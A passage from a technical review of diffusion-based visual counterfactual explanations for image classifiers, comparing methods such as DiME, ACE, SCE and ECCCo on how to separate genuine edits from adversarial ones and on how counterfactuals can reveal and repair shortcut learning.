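Ranking these edits by the usual measures of flip rate, LPIPS distance and FID would have given almost the opposite order. Apart from SimCLR, where many edits failed, the robust network's edits had the lowest flip rate, the largest LPIPS distance (0.38, against 0.29 to 0.32) and the worst FID, yet other classifiers recognised them most often. For AlexNet, removing the cone barely changed the flip rate and improved both LPIPS (from 0.32 to 0.28) and FID (from 1.16 to 1.04), but almost no other classifier recognised the resulting edits.

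The gradient borrowed from another network adds class features even when the network being explained is untrained, so better agreement with the cone may not mean a better explanation of the ordinary classifier.

The denoised estimate mattered mainly for getting the label to flip. Without it, the flip rate fell by 58 points for ConvNeXt, 55 for Swin and 45 for SimCLR, but by only 8 for AlexNet. Väth and colleagues suspect that AlexNet is less sensitive to noise because it is small and has learned few features.

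The choice of target also had a large effect. When the target was unrelated to the photograph, such as "guacamole" for a cheetah, oracle target accuracy fell by 14 to 35 points for every trained classifier except SimCLR, whose accuracy was already low. Väth and colleagues question whether counterfactuals between such distant classes make sense.

### Two readings of low agreement

Väth and colleagues, like Freiesleben, define adversarial examples by misclassification. They conclude that guidance by most of the classifiers produced adversarial examples under this definition, because the edited images did not belong to the target class.

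But they add that the low scores should not count against the counterfactual method, because the edits may correctly show that these classifiers rely on features of little importance to the class. In that case, users should trust the classifiers less despite their high accuracy.

The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these readings is right. Without the cone, the adversarial reading is more likely, because Augustin and colleagues had already seen that such edits hardly change the picture. Edits made with the cone are visible, and agreement of 30% to 60% could mean either that the edit partly succeeded or that the classifier behaves unusually.

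A network trained to imitate the explained classifier can help distinguish counterfactual edits from adversarial ones. It should have learned to use the same features, including the unimportant ones, so it should also respond to an edit that changes them. It is less likely to respond to noise that depends on the original network's exact weights.

### Retesting on a distilled copy

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* measures a non-adversarial rate, the share of successful edits that also change the prediction of a distilled copy of the classifier. Bender and Morik train the copy from different random starting weights so that attacks on the original's particular weights do not fool it too.

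The table compares four methods on two face tasks. In the second, the researchers added a small copyright tag to the corner of photographs so that it usually appeared with a smile, which gave the classifier a shortcut.

| Method | Flip rate, blond hair | Non-adversarial rate, blond hair | Flip rate, smile with tag | Non-adversarial rate, smile with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
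| DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| Smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) | 91.0% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 100% |

With the tag, about one in eight of DiME's successful edits also flipped the copy. Without it, that share, the non-adversarial rate, was 91.0% for smiles, so the planted shortcut made a large difference. The researchers report that ACE's edits were often hard to tell from the originals on the more difficult tasks, and that DiME's and FastDiME's looked similar.

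ACE did better than SCE on smiles without a tag. Its non-adversarial rate was 98.0%, compared with 92.6% for SCE, and it flipped 99% of the labels, compared with 81%. On the tag task, SCE's non-adversarial rate fell from 100% to 63.9% when the explained classifier was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-18, although it was still the highest.

The non-adversarial rate includes only edits that flip the label, so a method can score well by succeeding only on easy images. On the artificial Square dataset, ACE scored 100% but flipped only 3.4% of the labels. For blond hair, ACE had a higher rate than DiME, but multiplying each rate by the method's flip rate puts DiME ahead, with flips confirmed by the copy on about 59% of the photographs, compared with about 41% for ACE.

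### The 2026 reruns

The same research group repeated the blond-hair comparison in two later papers, with very different results for DiME and FastDiME. The confirmed flips for 2025 are the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate.

| Method | Non-adversarial rate, 2025 | Non-adversarial rate, October 2026 | Confirmed flips, 2025 | Confirmed flips, January 2026 | Confirmed flips, October 2026 |
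|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 64.1% | 19.9% | 59% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| FastDiME | 52.3% | 28.5% | 39% | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| SCE | 97.8% | 96.5% | 89% | 92.0% | 96.5% |

ACE's confirmed flips also fell, from about 41% in 2025 to 26.5% in January 2026.

The main difference is the classifier. The 2025 paper explained a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CelebA. Both 2026 papers trained a network from scratch on images in which gender matched hair colour 98% of the time. The planted tag had already lowered DiME's rate sharply in 2025, so the stronger shortcut probably explains much of the fall, but training from scratch may have contributed.

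Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. In October, Bender and colleagues ran DiME and SCE only once on this task because each run takes days of computing time. FastDiME's non-adversarial rate had a standard deviation of about nine points over four runs. The October figures for confirmed flips also count the better of two attempts for each photograph.

On the sixteen randomly chosen faces in the October paper, DiME and ACE flipped most labels through faint, low-contrast changes, which is consistent with their low non-adversarial rates. But SCE had a high rate despite its unnatural masks and textures. Bender and colleagues conclude that the rate cannot distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial pattern that works on several networks. They treat a high rate as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and give more weight to whether retraining on the edits improves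 the classifier, since the classifier should learn nothing from a meaningless pattern.

### How the tests can go wrong

Both tests assume that an adversarial change will not fool other networks, but it often does. Collins and colleagues made realistic adversarial images that fooled many classifiers, and Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that an attack on the explained classifier may also fool the oracle.

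Agreement also depends on which networks are compared. In Väth and colleagues' experiments without the cone projection, ConvNeXt assigned 28% of the edits made for Swin to the target class, while AlexNet assigned 11% and the robust ResNet-50 1%. ConvNeXt may agree with Swin more often because the two learned similar features of the classes or because they have similar weaknesses.

An oracle's accuracy limits the scores that edits can get. The robust ResNet-50 classifies only about 58% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so it might misclassify many photographs of the target class. This may be one reason why ordinary classifiers' edits scored lower with it than with any other oracle, even though the cone projection had used its gradient to make them. Another likely reason is that small changes rarely alter a robust model's output.

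Testing on a distilled copy may favour SCE in particular, because SCE also searches for edits on a distilled copy of the classifier. Patterns that distillation tends to pass on could affect both copies, even if those patterns mean nothing to a person. However, two results suggest this advantage is limited. ACE, which does not use a copy, beat SCE on plain smiles, and in the Square ablation, SCE without manifold projection scored only 41.4% although it still searched on a copy. Testing SCE's edits on networks trained directly on the labels would give a fairer comparison.

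The tests can also reject a meaningful edit because it is small. Suppose the explained classifier labels a face "smiling" when the corners of the mouth rise above 0, while the copy's threshold is 0.1. An edit that raises them to 0.05 changes the mouth but counts as adversarial, while an edit that raises them to 0.3 passes. Methods that push the classifier to high confidence therefore have an advantage over methods that stop as soon as the label flips.

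Shortcuts cause a more basic problem. In the earlier example, a blond-hair classifier relies on gender, and an edit turns a blond woman into a blond man. The next table shows which labels three other networks would probably give to several edits of her photograph, assuming each edit makes the explained classifier output "non-blond".

| Edit | Distilled copy | Network trained on the same biased data | Network trained on balanced data |
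|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to one network | Blond | Blond | Blond |
| Darker hair | Non-blond | Non-blond | Non-blond |
| Man with blond hair | Non-blond | Non-blond | Blond |
| Adversarial pattern that transfers | Non-blond | Non-blond | Either |

The network trained on the same biased data accepts the blond man only because it has learned the same shortcut. The network trained on balanced data correctly says that his hair is blond, but filtering with it would discard the edit that reveals the shortcut. Väth and colleagues' oracles all learned from ImageNet, so they may share shortcuts common in its photographs.

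Testing an edit on both a distilled copy and a balanced network gives more information than testing it on either alone. If neither predicts the new label, the edit is probably adversarial or too small. If both predict it, the edit has probably changed the feature that defines the class. If only the copy predicts it, the edit may reveal a shortcut, but it may also contain an adversarial pattern that transfers. A person still has to look at the image in that case.

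Artificial datasets avoid some of this uncertainty because researchers know which feature determines the label. Hvilshøj and colleagues used FakeMNIST, which gives handwritten digits random labels and colours ten pixels in the top-left corner according to the label. A correct counterfactual changes those ten pixels and leaves the digit unchanged. An oracle trained on ordinary digits would reject this edit, and the edit is so small that it might look like an attack. The copyright tag allows a similar check, since the researchers know exactly where it is.

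### Human judgement

If an adversarial example is an image to which a person would still give the original label, the most direct test is to ask people to label the edited images. Other classifiers are only a substitute, because even adversarially robust ones matched participants' answers less often than participants matched each other in the 2026 study of human-aligned categorisation.

Most user studies of counterfactuals have not tested whether an edit is adversarial. The DVCE study evaluated the quality of the edits, and Sobieski and colleagues' 2025 study evaluated their usefulness. *V-CECE*, also from 2025, comes closer to a direct test with its street scenes, because people judged for themselves whether it was safe to go in the edited scene.

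Automatic tests have practical advantages over human judgements. Väth and colleagues object that human judgements are subjective and too laborious to collect for large image datasets, and that researchers may show only their best examples. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* adds that people may favour explanations that match their expectations. An edit that changes only a mouth might look more convincing than one that changes a copyright tag, even if the classifier relies on the tag.

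Qiao and colleagues used vision-language models as human-like evaluators in 2025. Researchers can assess more images this way, but these models may have learned some of the same associations as the classifier.

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues still listed a blinded human study, using unfiltered edits from every method, as future work. Participants in such a study could view each edited image without its original or the name of the method and say what it depicts, then view the pair and say what changed. Their first answers would show whether the edit had reached the target class. Their second answers would help distinguish an invisible attack from a visible change to a shortcut, such as a blond woman becoming a blond man.

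## Whether the edit shows the classifier or the diffusion model

An edit can pass every test for adversarial changes and still mislead, because the diffusion model also shapes the picture. If an edited face has blond hair and make-up, a viewer may take both as reasons for the label "blond", even though the diffusion model may have added the make-up. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such methods explain one black box with another. This makes it hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior or artefacts of the search.

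### The prior multiplied by the classifier

Classifier guidance combines the two models by design. *Class-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion* (2023), which applies guidance to microscope images, writes each guided step as a product:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y′) = Z · p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · p(y′ | xₜ₋₁)

The first probability on the right is the diffusion model's ordinary denoising step, the second comes from the classifier, and Z makes the total equal 1. If every step were exact, a finished image x′ would appear with a probability proportional to

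p(x′) · p(y′ | x′)^s

where s is the guidance scale. When the classifier gives two images the same probability, the prior p(x′) alone determines how often each one appears.

In CelebA, for example, blond hair often occurs with heavy make-up, as Bender and colleagues point out. Suppose a classifier uses only hair colour, and 80% of the blond people in the diffusion model's training data wear make-up. The program starts from a dark-haired face without make-up and adds enough noise to hide both features. Guidance then turns the hair blond. Since make-up does not affect the classifier's output, it stays as common among blond faces as in the training data. About 80% of the edits therefore add make-up that has nothing to do with the decision.

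A closeness penalty reduces this share but does not eliminate it. If the penalty multiplies the odds of adding make-up by e^(−2), or about 0.135, the odds fall from 4 to 0.54, and 35% of the edits still add make-up. Starting from a less noisy photograph would also reduce the share.

Now suppose a second classifier does use make-up. It gives blond faces with make-up a 90% probability of being "blond" and those without make-up 60%. The table shows, for each classifier, the share of blond edits that add make-up. The last column uses a different diffusion model, for which only 40% of blond people wear make-up.

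| Classifier and guidance scale | 80% prior | 80% prior with penalty | 40% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair only, any scale | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Hair and make-up, scale 1 | 86% | 45% | 50% |
| Hair and make-up, scale 10 | 99.6% | 97% | 97% |

At a scale of 1, the two classifiers produce similar edits, so one face with make-up is weak evidence of which classifier produced it. A higher scale amplifies the features that the classifier uses but doesn't change the share of faces with make-up for the hair-only classifier.

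The prior can also hide a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose a smile and a copyright tag each raise the probability of "smiling" to 95%. If half of the faces in the prior smile but only one in a thousand has the tag, smiles will outnumber tags by about 500 to 1 in the edits, and a user will probably never see the tag.

These calculations assume that the diffusion model has learned the correct frequencies, but the model only approximates the true distribution of images, so its errors also affect the explanation. Guidance can add more errors when the diffusion model takes attributes as input. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that using one guidance scale for all attributes causes large changes in attributes that should have stayed the same. They reduced these changes by giving groups of attributes separate scales, based on a causal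 graph. They aimed to simulate hypothetical images rather than explain a classifier, but counterfactual methods that guide a diffusion model with a prompt may have the same problem.

### An untrained network as a control

One way to measure the classifier's contribution is to replace it with an untrained network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about language models, cites earlier work for the principle that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same output after the model's weights are randomised.

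Väth and colleagues ran this control for DVCE-style guidance. They gave AlexNet, an early image classifier, random weights and used it as the explained classifier. Cone projection still mixed in the gradient of a robust ResNet-50. The untrained network never assigned an edit to the target class, but other classifiers did so for 14% to 23% of the edits. For each of these other classifiers, the table compares this share with the share when the trained AlexNet was explained.

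| Judging classifier | Untrained, cone | Untrained, no cone | Trained, cone | Trained, no cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 21% | 1% | 32% | 3% |
| U-Net | 22% | 1% | 43% | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | 17% | 1% | 38% | 8% |
| Swin | 14% | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Trained AlexNet | 23% | 4% | – | – |

Other classifiers recognised the target class in the untrained network's edits between a third and two thirds as often as in the trained AlexNet's edits. Much of what makes AlexNet's edits recognisable may therefore come from the robust classifier. The share is uncertain because a trained network's gradient can reinforce or oppose the gradient borrowed from the robust classifier. The results also varied widely between source classes.

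Without the cone, the untrained network's edits almost never showed the target class. The diffusion model had no class labels, so nothing in it favoured a leopard when the target was "leopard". In this experiment, the class features came from the borrowed gradient rather than from the prior. In the make-up problem, the prior does add a feature, but only after the classifier has steered the image towards blond hair.

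Väth and colleagues recommend rejecting every image that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all of the untrained network's edits but only about 1% of the trained AlexNet's, and the borrowed features would remain in the rest. In the make-up example it would remove nothing, since the classifier labels every blond face "blond".

A changed label does not prove that the classifier guided the edit. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME without guidance, 8.6% of the labels still flipped, and those images would pass the rejection step.

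### Plausibility or faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model works. Researchers disagree about which to prioritize.

Oueslati and colleagues treat plausibility as a requirement. In their view, adversarial edits exploit weaknesses in the classifier instead of changing concepts that people understand, and a generative model is a principled way to keep the edits meaningful. This fits Jeanneret and colleagues' warning that an unrealistic edit leaves the reason for the new label unclear. On this view, the prior's contribution has to be accepted to get an edit that people can understand.

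Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) prioritize faithfulness to the classifier in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The classifier was highly confident in all three results, but they looked very different. Plain gradient search left the digit almost unchanged, and a search for low uncertainty yielded something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches through a variational autoencoder, produced the most convincing 7. But the autoencoder had learned from the data what a 7 looks like, so the result did not show whether the classifier had learned it too.

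Kelly and colleagues argue that realism is unnecessary for an audit. If a small change with no medical meaning changes a classifier's output to a disease, the auditor needs to see that change. An edit that adds a more realistic tumour could hide the problem.

The two sides ask partly different questions. A prior helps show which realistic changes would alter a decision, but finding any weakness in a classifier may require edits that no prior would produce. Either way, an edit's realism does not show that the classifier used every visible change.

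### Energy-constrained counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues define a plausible counterfactual as a sample from the true distribution of the target class. A faithful one is a sample from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for that class. Classifiers are not built to generate images, but their scores can serve this purpose. The energy of an image x for the target class is the negative of the classifier's raw score for that class:

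E(x | y′) = −(raw score of y′)

Starting from random values, a program repeatedly lowers the energy and adds noise:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε² / 2) · ∇E(xⱼ | y′) + ε · r

Here ε sets the step size and r is fresh random noise. After many steps, the samples approximate what the classifier has learned about the class. The unfaithfulness score is a counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and the implausibility score is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

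Their method, ECCCo, uses no generative model. It minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x′, x) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the usual classification loss and distance. The third favours images with low energy. The last, Ω, penalises uncertainty. It is based on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to work out which labels the classifier cannot rule out for an image, and Ω grows with the number of these labels.

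The table compares ECCCo with REVISE and with plain search, the method of Wachter and colleagues. Lower values are better. The digit and housing results use different distance measures, so values can be compared only within a dataset.

| Data and classifier | Unfaithfulness, ECCCo | REVISE | Plain search | Implausibility, ECCCo | REVISE | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.420 | 0.301 | 0.344 |
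| Digits, convolutional network | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.249 | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.335 |
| Housing, ordinary networks | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.04 | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Housing, networks also trained to generate data | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The housing results fit the argument well. ECCCo's counterfactuals were nearly as plausible as REVISE's for networks that had also learned to generate data, but far less plausible for ordinary networks. This may accurately reflect how little the ordinary networks had learned about realistic data. REVISE's counterfactuals were plausible for both kinds of network, so their plausibility didn't indicate how much a network had learned.

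The evidence for images is much weaker. On digits, ECCCo lowered unfaithfulness by at most 2% and made the images less plausible than plain search did. ECCCo+, a variant that confines the search to the main directions of variation in the data, recovered most of the plausibility. For the convolutional network, its implausibility was 0.310 and its unfaithfulness was the same as ECCCo's.

The measure of faithfulness also favours ECCCo, because the method lowers the same energy that is used to generate the comparison samples. Energy is the negative of a raw score, so an adversarial pattern that raises the score also lowers the energy. Low energy therefore cannot rule out an adversarial edit, which under this definition may even count as faithful to a fragile classifier.

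In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues kept the energy term but dropped the uncertainty term, because they considered the energy term the main source of faithfulness. They used the resulting counterfactuals to train classifiers whose faithful explanations are also plausible. They did not expect a classifier to learn much from REVISE's counterfactuals, which depend largely on the quality of the autoencoder.

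### Reflecting features across the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, choose the edit in the classifier's own feature space. Many classifiers first turn an image into a list of features z and then apply a linear layer. For two classes, the boundary in this space is the flat surface w · z + b = 0, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the features straight towards it:

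zₖ = z − 2k · (w · z + b) · w / ‖w‖²

At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach the mirror image of the starting point, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. A digit that was 90% "4" and 10% "9" is now 90% "9". The step to the boundary uses DeepFool's formula, applied to features instead of pixels, and no generative model influences its direction.

Making an image still requires a decoder that turns the features back into pixels. Chowdhury and colleagues train one for each classifier without changing the classifier. The training rewards images that look real, match the intended features and receive the intended probabilities. Because the features lack fine detail, the decoder also receives information from the classifier's earlier layers, and a heatmap limits where it can make changes.

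When the researchers trained the decoder to keep each edit close to the original in pixels, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the label. They replaced this loss with one that preserves ratios between distances. If the edited image's features are twice as far from the original's as from those of a target-class image, its pixels should also be roughly twice as far from the original's as from the target-class image's.

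Blurring each edited image slightly and classifying it again tests for adversarial changes. The table shows the share of edited images assigned to the target class before and after blurring. For Mirror-CFE, it uses the first image past the decision boundary. PGD is the projected gradient descent attack, and ExpGAN and C3LT use generative models.

| Method | Digits, before | Digits, after | Blood cells, before | Blood cells, after |
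|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 74% | 99% | 99% |
| ExpGAN | 100% | 61% | 60% | 50% |
| C3LT | 100% | 79% | 99% | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Mirror-CFE did best on digits, but the test failed on blood cells, where even the plain attack survived blurring. Chowdhury and colleagues also call their own blood-cell example and two of their three clothing examples adversarial when the classifier's prediction first flips. Moving the features further past the decision boundary made the changes visible.

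The classifier's confidence in the decoded images differed from the intended value by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average. The decoder therefore follows the chosen path closely, but it was trained to do so, and the researchers did not measure the other methods in the same way. The decoder also learned from real images how to produce realistic ones, so it could add make-up along with blond hair even if the classifier's features do not record make-up. Mirror-CFE takes the direction of the edit from the classifier, but some of the visible changes may come from the decoder.

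The method also needs a classifier that averages its features over the whole image before the last layer, which is rare among vision transformers.

### Editing without a generative model

Kelly and colleagues avoid the decoder as well. To turn a scan labelled healthy into one labelled diseased, their method works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar training image that the classifier labels diseased.
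2. It looks up the smallest set of pixels in that image that is enough to keep the label when everything else is masked. A search that repeatedly masks parts of each image finds these sets in advance.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and gradually moves the pixels inside it towards values from that set.
4. If the label does not change, it tries a larger rectangle.
5. It smooths the outline of the successful edit.

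The researchers tested their method alongside MoPaDi, which is based on a diffusion autoencoder, on 560 brain-scan slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. On the brain scans, their method flipped 85% of labels within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. MoPaDi's successful edits were much further from the originals, and some of its images seemed to show a different sample. On the skin lesions, their method flipped 67% of labels within a distance of 0.48, but MoPaDi flipped more when larger changes were allowed.

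The edits were not tested on a second classifier, so some may be adversarial. Removing the generator removes its prior, but also the main protection against meaningless edits.

### Checks that separate the two models

**A user can undo each change and query the classifier again.** In the make-up example, the user would remove the make-up from the edited face and keep the blond hair. If the label stays "blond", the make-up was unnecessary. Restoring the dark hair while keeping the make-up should then change the label back. If either change alone is enough to flip the label, undoing them one at a time won't change it, so the user should also apply each change to the original separately.

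*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) automates part of this check. Its method searches for the smallest region in which swapping pixels between the original and the counterfactual changes the classifier's decision. This works for make-up or glasses but less well for changes that overlap, such as age and expression. The swapped region may also have visible edges that affect the classifier.

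Using a different editing tool can make the check more independent. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* did this in 2025 for a network that predicts a number from a face. After the counterfactuals suggested that glasses mattered, the researchers masked the eye area in other photographs and added glasses with a commercial image editor. The network's predictions changed, so the effect did not depend on the diffusion model that had suggested it.

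DiDAE uses a related check to verify its flips. Bender and colleagues caution that the check confirms only that the intended component moved, not that the component corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

If the classifier is swapped while the photograph, the diffusion model and the random noise stay the same, any difference between the edits comes from the classifier. The noise must stay fixed because a new draw also changes the edit. The most informative comparison uses classifiers with a known difference. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), which introduced DiVE, compared a smile classifier that had learned to rely on gender with one that had not. The researchers counted how often the edits changed the person's apparent gender and compared this share with the classifier's measured bias. DiVE detected the bias better than an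 earlier method, even though its autoencoder had not been trained on the biased data.

Comparing edits with the classifier's measured bias is better than rewarding edits that change gender, because the diffusion model's prior can change gender even when the classifier ignores it. In the make-up example, a good explanation of the hair-only classifier would add make-up in 0% of cases, not 35% or 80%. However, small differences between classifiers take many edits to detect. Without fixed noise, reliably telling 80% from 86% would take several hundred edits per classifier.

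**Swapping the diffusion model** can help show whether a feature comes from the prior. If it does, it should become rarer when the new prior contains less of it. In the table above, the share for the hair-only classifier fell from 80% to 40%. The new model should be trained on different or deliberately balanced data, because two models trained on the same photographs will probably share the same associations, and agreement between them is then weak evidence.

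In 2025, Sobieski and colleagues replaced the generator in their region-restricted method and compared flip rates and realism, but not whether the same features appeared. *GRAIL* (2026) explains time-series models and can use any of three generators, including a diffusion model. The paper warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness while making the test less informative. The researchers therefore checked whether the generator's predictions matched held-out data, and found that its uncertainty was wrong on exactly the kinds of data where the explanations had scored as most faithful.

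Zeng and colleagues note that methods such as LDCE and TIME rely on conditioning or supervision beyond the explained classifier, such as a prompt for the target class. Diffusion models trained without labels or captions, like those in DiME and DVCE, avoid this problem. They can still add make-up to blond faces, because they learn from the training photographs which features occur together.

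## Finding and repairing shortcuts with counterfactual images

The diffusion model contributes part of every edit, but the images can still be useful if they help someone find a shortcut or make the classifier more accurate.

Edited images have the clearest advantage over heatmaps when a shortcut has no single location, as with a hospital's stain colour, or involves an object's size, as with the follicles. In 2025, Bender and colleagues added that heatmaps cannot highlight a missing feature.

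However, some methods rarely edit features that cover a large area. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tested four methods on Square, the artificial dataset in which the classifier relies on the brightness of the background. The background rate, which shows whether the edits reveal this reliance, was 104% for the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. ACE flipped too few labels for its rate to be informative. DiME flipped about a third of the labels, but its images would not have led a user to the shortcut. Methods may neglect large features because they penalise the number of changed pixels, which favours features that cover a small area.

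### Photographs of a frown and of high cheekbones

Jeanneret and colleagues tested two of ACE's suggestions in the real world. They looked through edits for the CelebA-HQ age and smile classifiers and noticed that many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown. They then photographed one person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the age classifier's prediction changed from "young" to "old".

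The smile edits suggested that the classifier also responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled a photograph of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones "smiling", and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

These photographs contain no generated pixels, so neither the diffusion model nor an adversarial pattern can explain the results. But there is very little evidence, since the frown test used only one person and the researchers reported no counts or error rates for either test. They also chose the two ideas after browsing the edits, and did not say how many other ideas would have failed. Photographs of several dozen people, with and without each feature, would show how general the effects are.

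### Adding and removing a suspected shortcut

Weng and colleagues used FastDiME to measure how much a classifier depends on a suspected shortcut. To test whether a classifier that detects enlarged hearts relies on pacemakers, they trained a second classifier to recognise pacemakers and used it to guide the diffusion model in adding a pacemaker to an X-ray or removing one. The heart classifier then scores the original and edited X-rays, and the difference between the scores measures its dependence on pacemakers. The heart classifier plays no part in making the edit, so the edit cannot be an adversarial pattern fitted to it.

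The researchers trained classifiers with known amounts of bias. Each task had three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the positive label contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut did not help to predict the label. The table shows the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence when the shortcut was added or removed.

| Label | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
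|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The measure ranked the classifiers correctly on all four tasks. A single value is harder to interpret, because confidence still changed by about 0.1 for three of the four unbiased classifiers. Averaging the changes with their signs helps, since unrelated effects of the editing partly cancel out. Removing a pacemaker lowered the most biased classifier's confidence that the heart was enlarged by 0.40 on average, but hardly affected the unbiased classifier's confidence.

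Testing in both directions also matters. For the most biased classifier of collapsed lungs, adding a chest drain to an image raised the classifier's confidence by 0.22, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so testing only removal would have greatly underestimated the bias.

A simpler check compares a classifier's performance on biased and balanced data. For the most biased heart classifier, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.98 on biased data to 0.58 on balanced data, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. However, if pacemakers often appear together with text markers, this drop does not show which of the two the classifier uses. Changing only the pacemaker in an image can show whether the classifier relies on it.

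But the diffusion model may have learned the same correlation, so it may also change signs of disease when it edits the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifiers for the medical datasets only on images of diseased patients, and they used masks to limit the edits. Their method requires someone to name the shortcut first. They suggest adding the edited images to the training data to repair the classifier, but they did not test this.

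### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

In 2023, Bender and colleagues introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses edits both to find shortcuts and to remove them. It works as follows:

1. For each training image, the program generates a counterfactual that flips the classifier's label.
2. A teacher compares the edit with the original and decides whether it is a true counterfactual, which changes the feature that defines the class, or a false one.
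3. The program discards the true counterfactuals and adds the false ones to the training data with their original labels.
4. The program retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset. It can then repeat the process.

The added images weaken the link between the shortcut and the label. Suppose the background matches the label in 980 of 1,000 training images. Adding 400 edited images with the opposite background but the original label lowers the share of matching images from 98% to 70%. The background then predicts the label poorly, so the classifier has to learn other features.

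Other repair methods give more weight to the rare images in which the shortcut does not match the label. They fail if the training data contains no such images, whereas counterfactual knowledge distillation can create them. In 2025, Bender and colleagues found that counterfactual knowledge distillation still worked when the shortcut and the label were perfectly correlated, both on Square and on the smile data with a planted copyright tag.

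The teacher can be a person, a program that knows where the defining feature is, or an oracle (a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation). All three improved a classifier on a version of Square with a weaker correlation, and the oracle did best. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit depended on correct feedback and not just on more images.

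Most experiments use an oracle so that nobody has to inspect thousands of edits. This makes the experiments reproducible but less realistic, because someone with enough unbiased data to train an oracle could train the classifier on it instead. An oracle can also label edits that a person could not interpret, so a successful repair does not show that anyone could have learned about the shortcut from the images.

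The success of a repair is measured by the gain, which is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, half of the errors disappear and the gain is 50%. A negative gain means retraining made the classifier worse. The test data must not contain the spurious correlation, or a classifier could score well by using the shortcut.

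Of the 1,507 images in the follicle dataset, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so a classifier that used only size would be right about 82% of the time. Its group accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each of the four combinations of size and type, would be only 50%.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation with SCE raised the follicle classifier's group accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%, reducing its error by about 53%. The best competing method reached 79.8%, although Bender and colleagues had given it correct group labels. The edits they show changed the follicle's size before the repair and the granulosa cells that define the class afterwards. This result is particularly important because the correlation between size and type occurs naturally.

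### Gains with four methods

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) benchmarked methods with the same procedure, using an oracle as the teacher. In its version of Camelyon17, all the tumour images came from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from another. The table gives the gain for each method.

| Data and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
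| Smile with copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Smile with copyright tag, vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

A high flip rate did not predict a useful repair. On the tag data with the ResNet-18, DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but retraining on its edits removed only 3% of the errors. ACE flipped just 34%, but retraining on its edits gave a much larger gain. On Camelyon17, DiME flipped 93% of the labels, and retraining on its edits made the classifier slightly worse.

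SCE had the highest gain every time, but the same researchers designed both it and the benchmark. Its gain was also much smaller on Camelyon17 than on the artificial data. A stain affects the whole image, which may make it harder to change separately from the tissue. Recognising tumours is also difficult in itself, so some of the errors counted in the gain may have nothing to do with the hospital.

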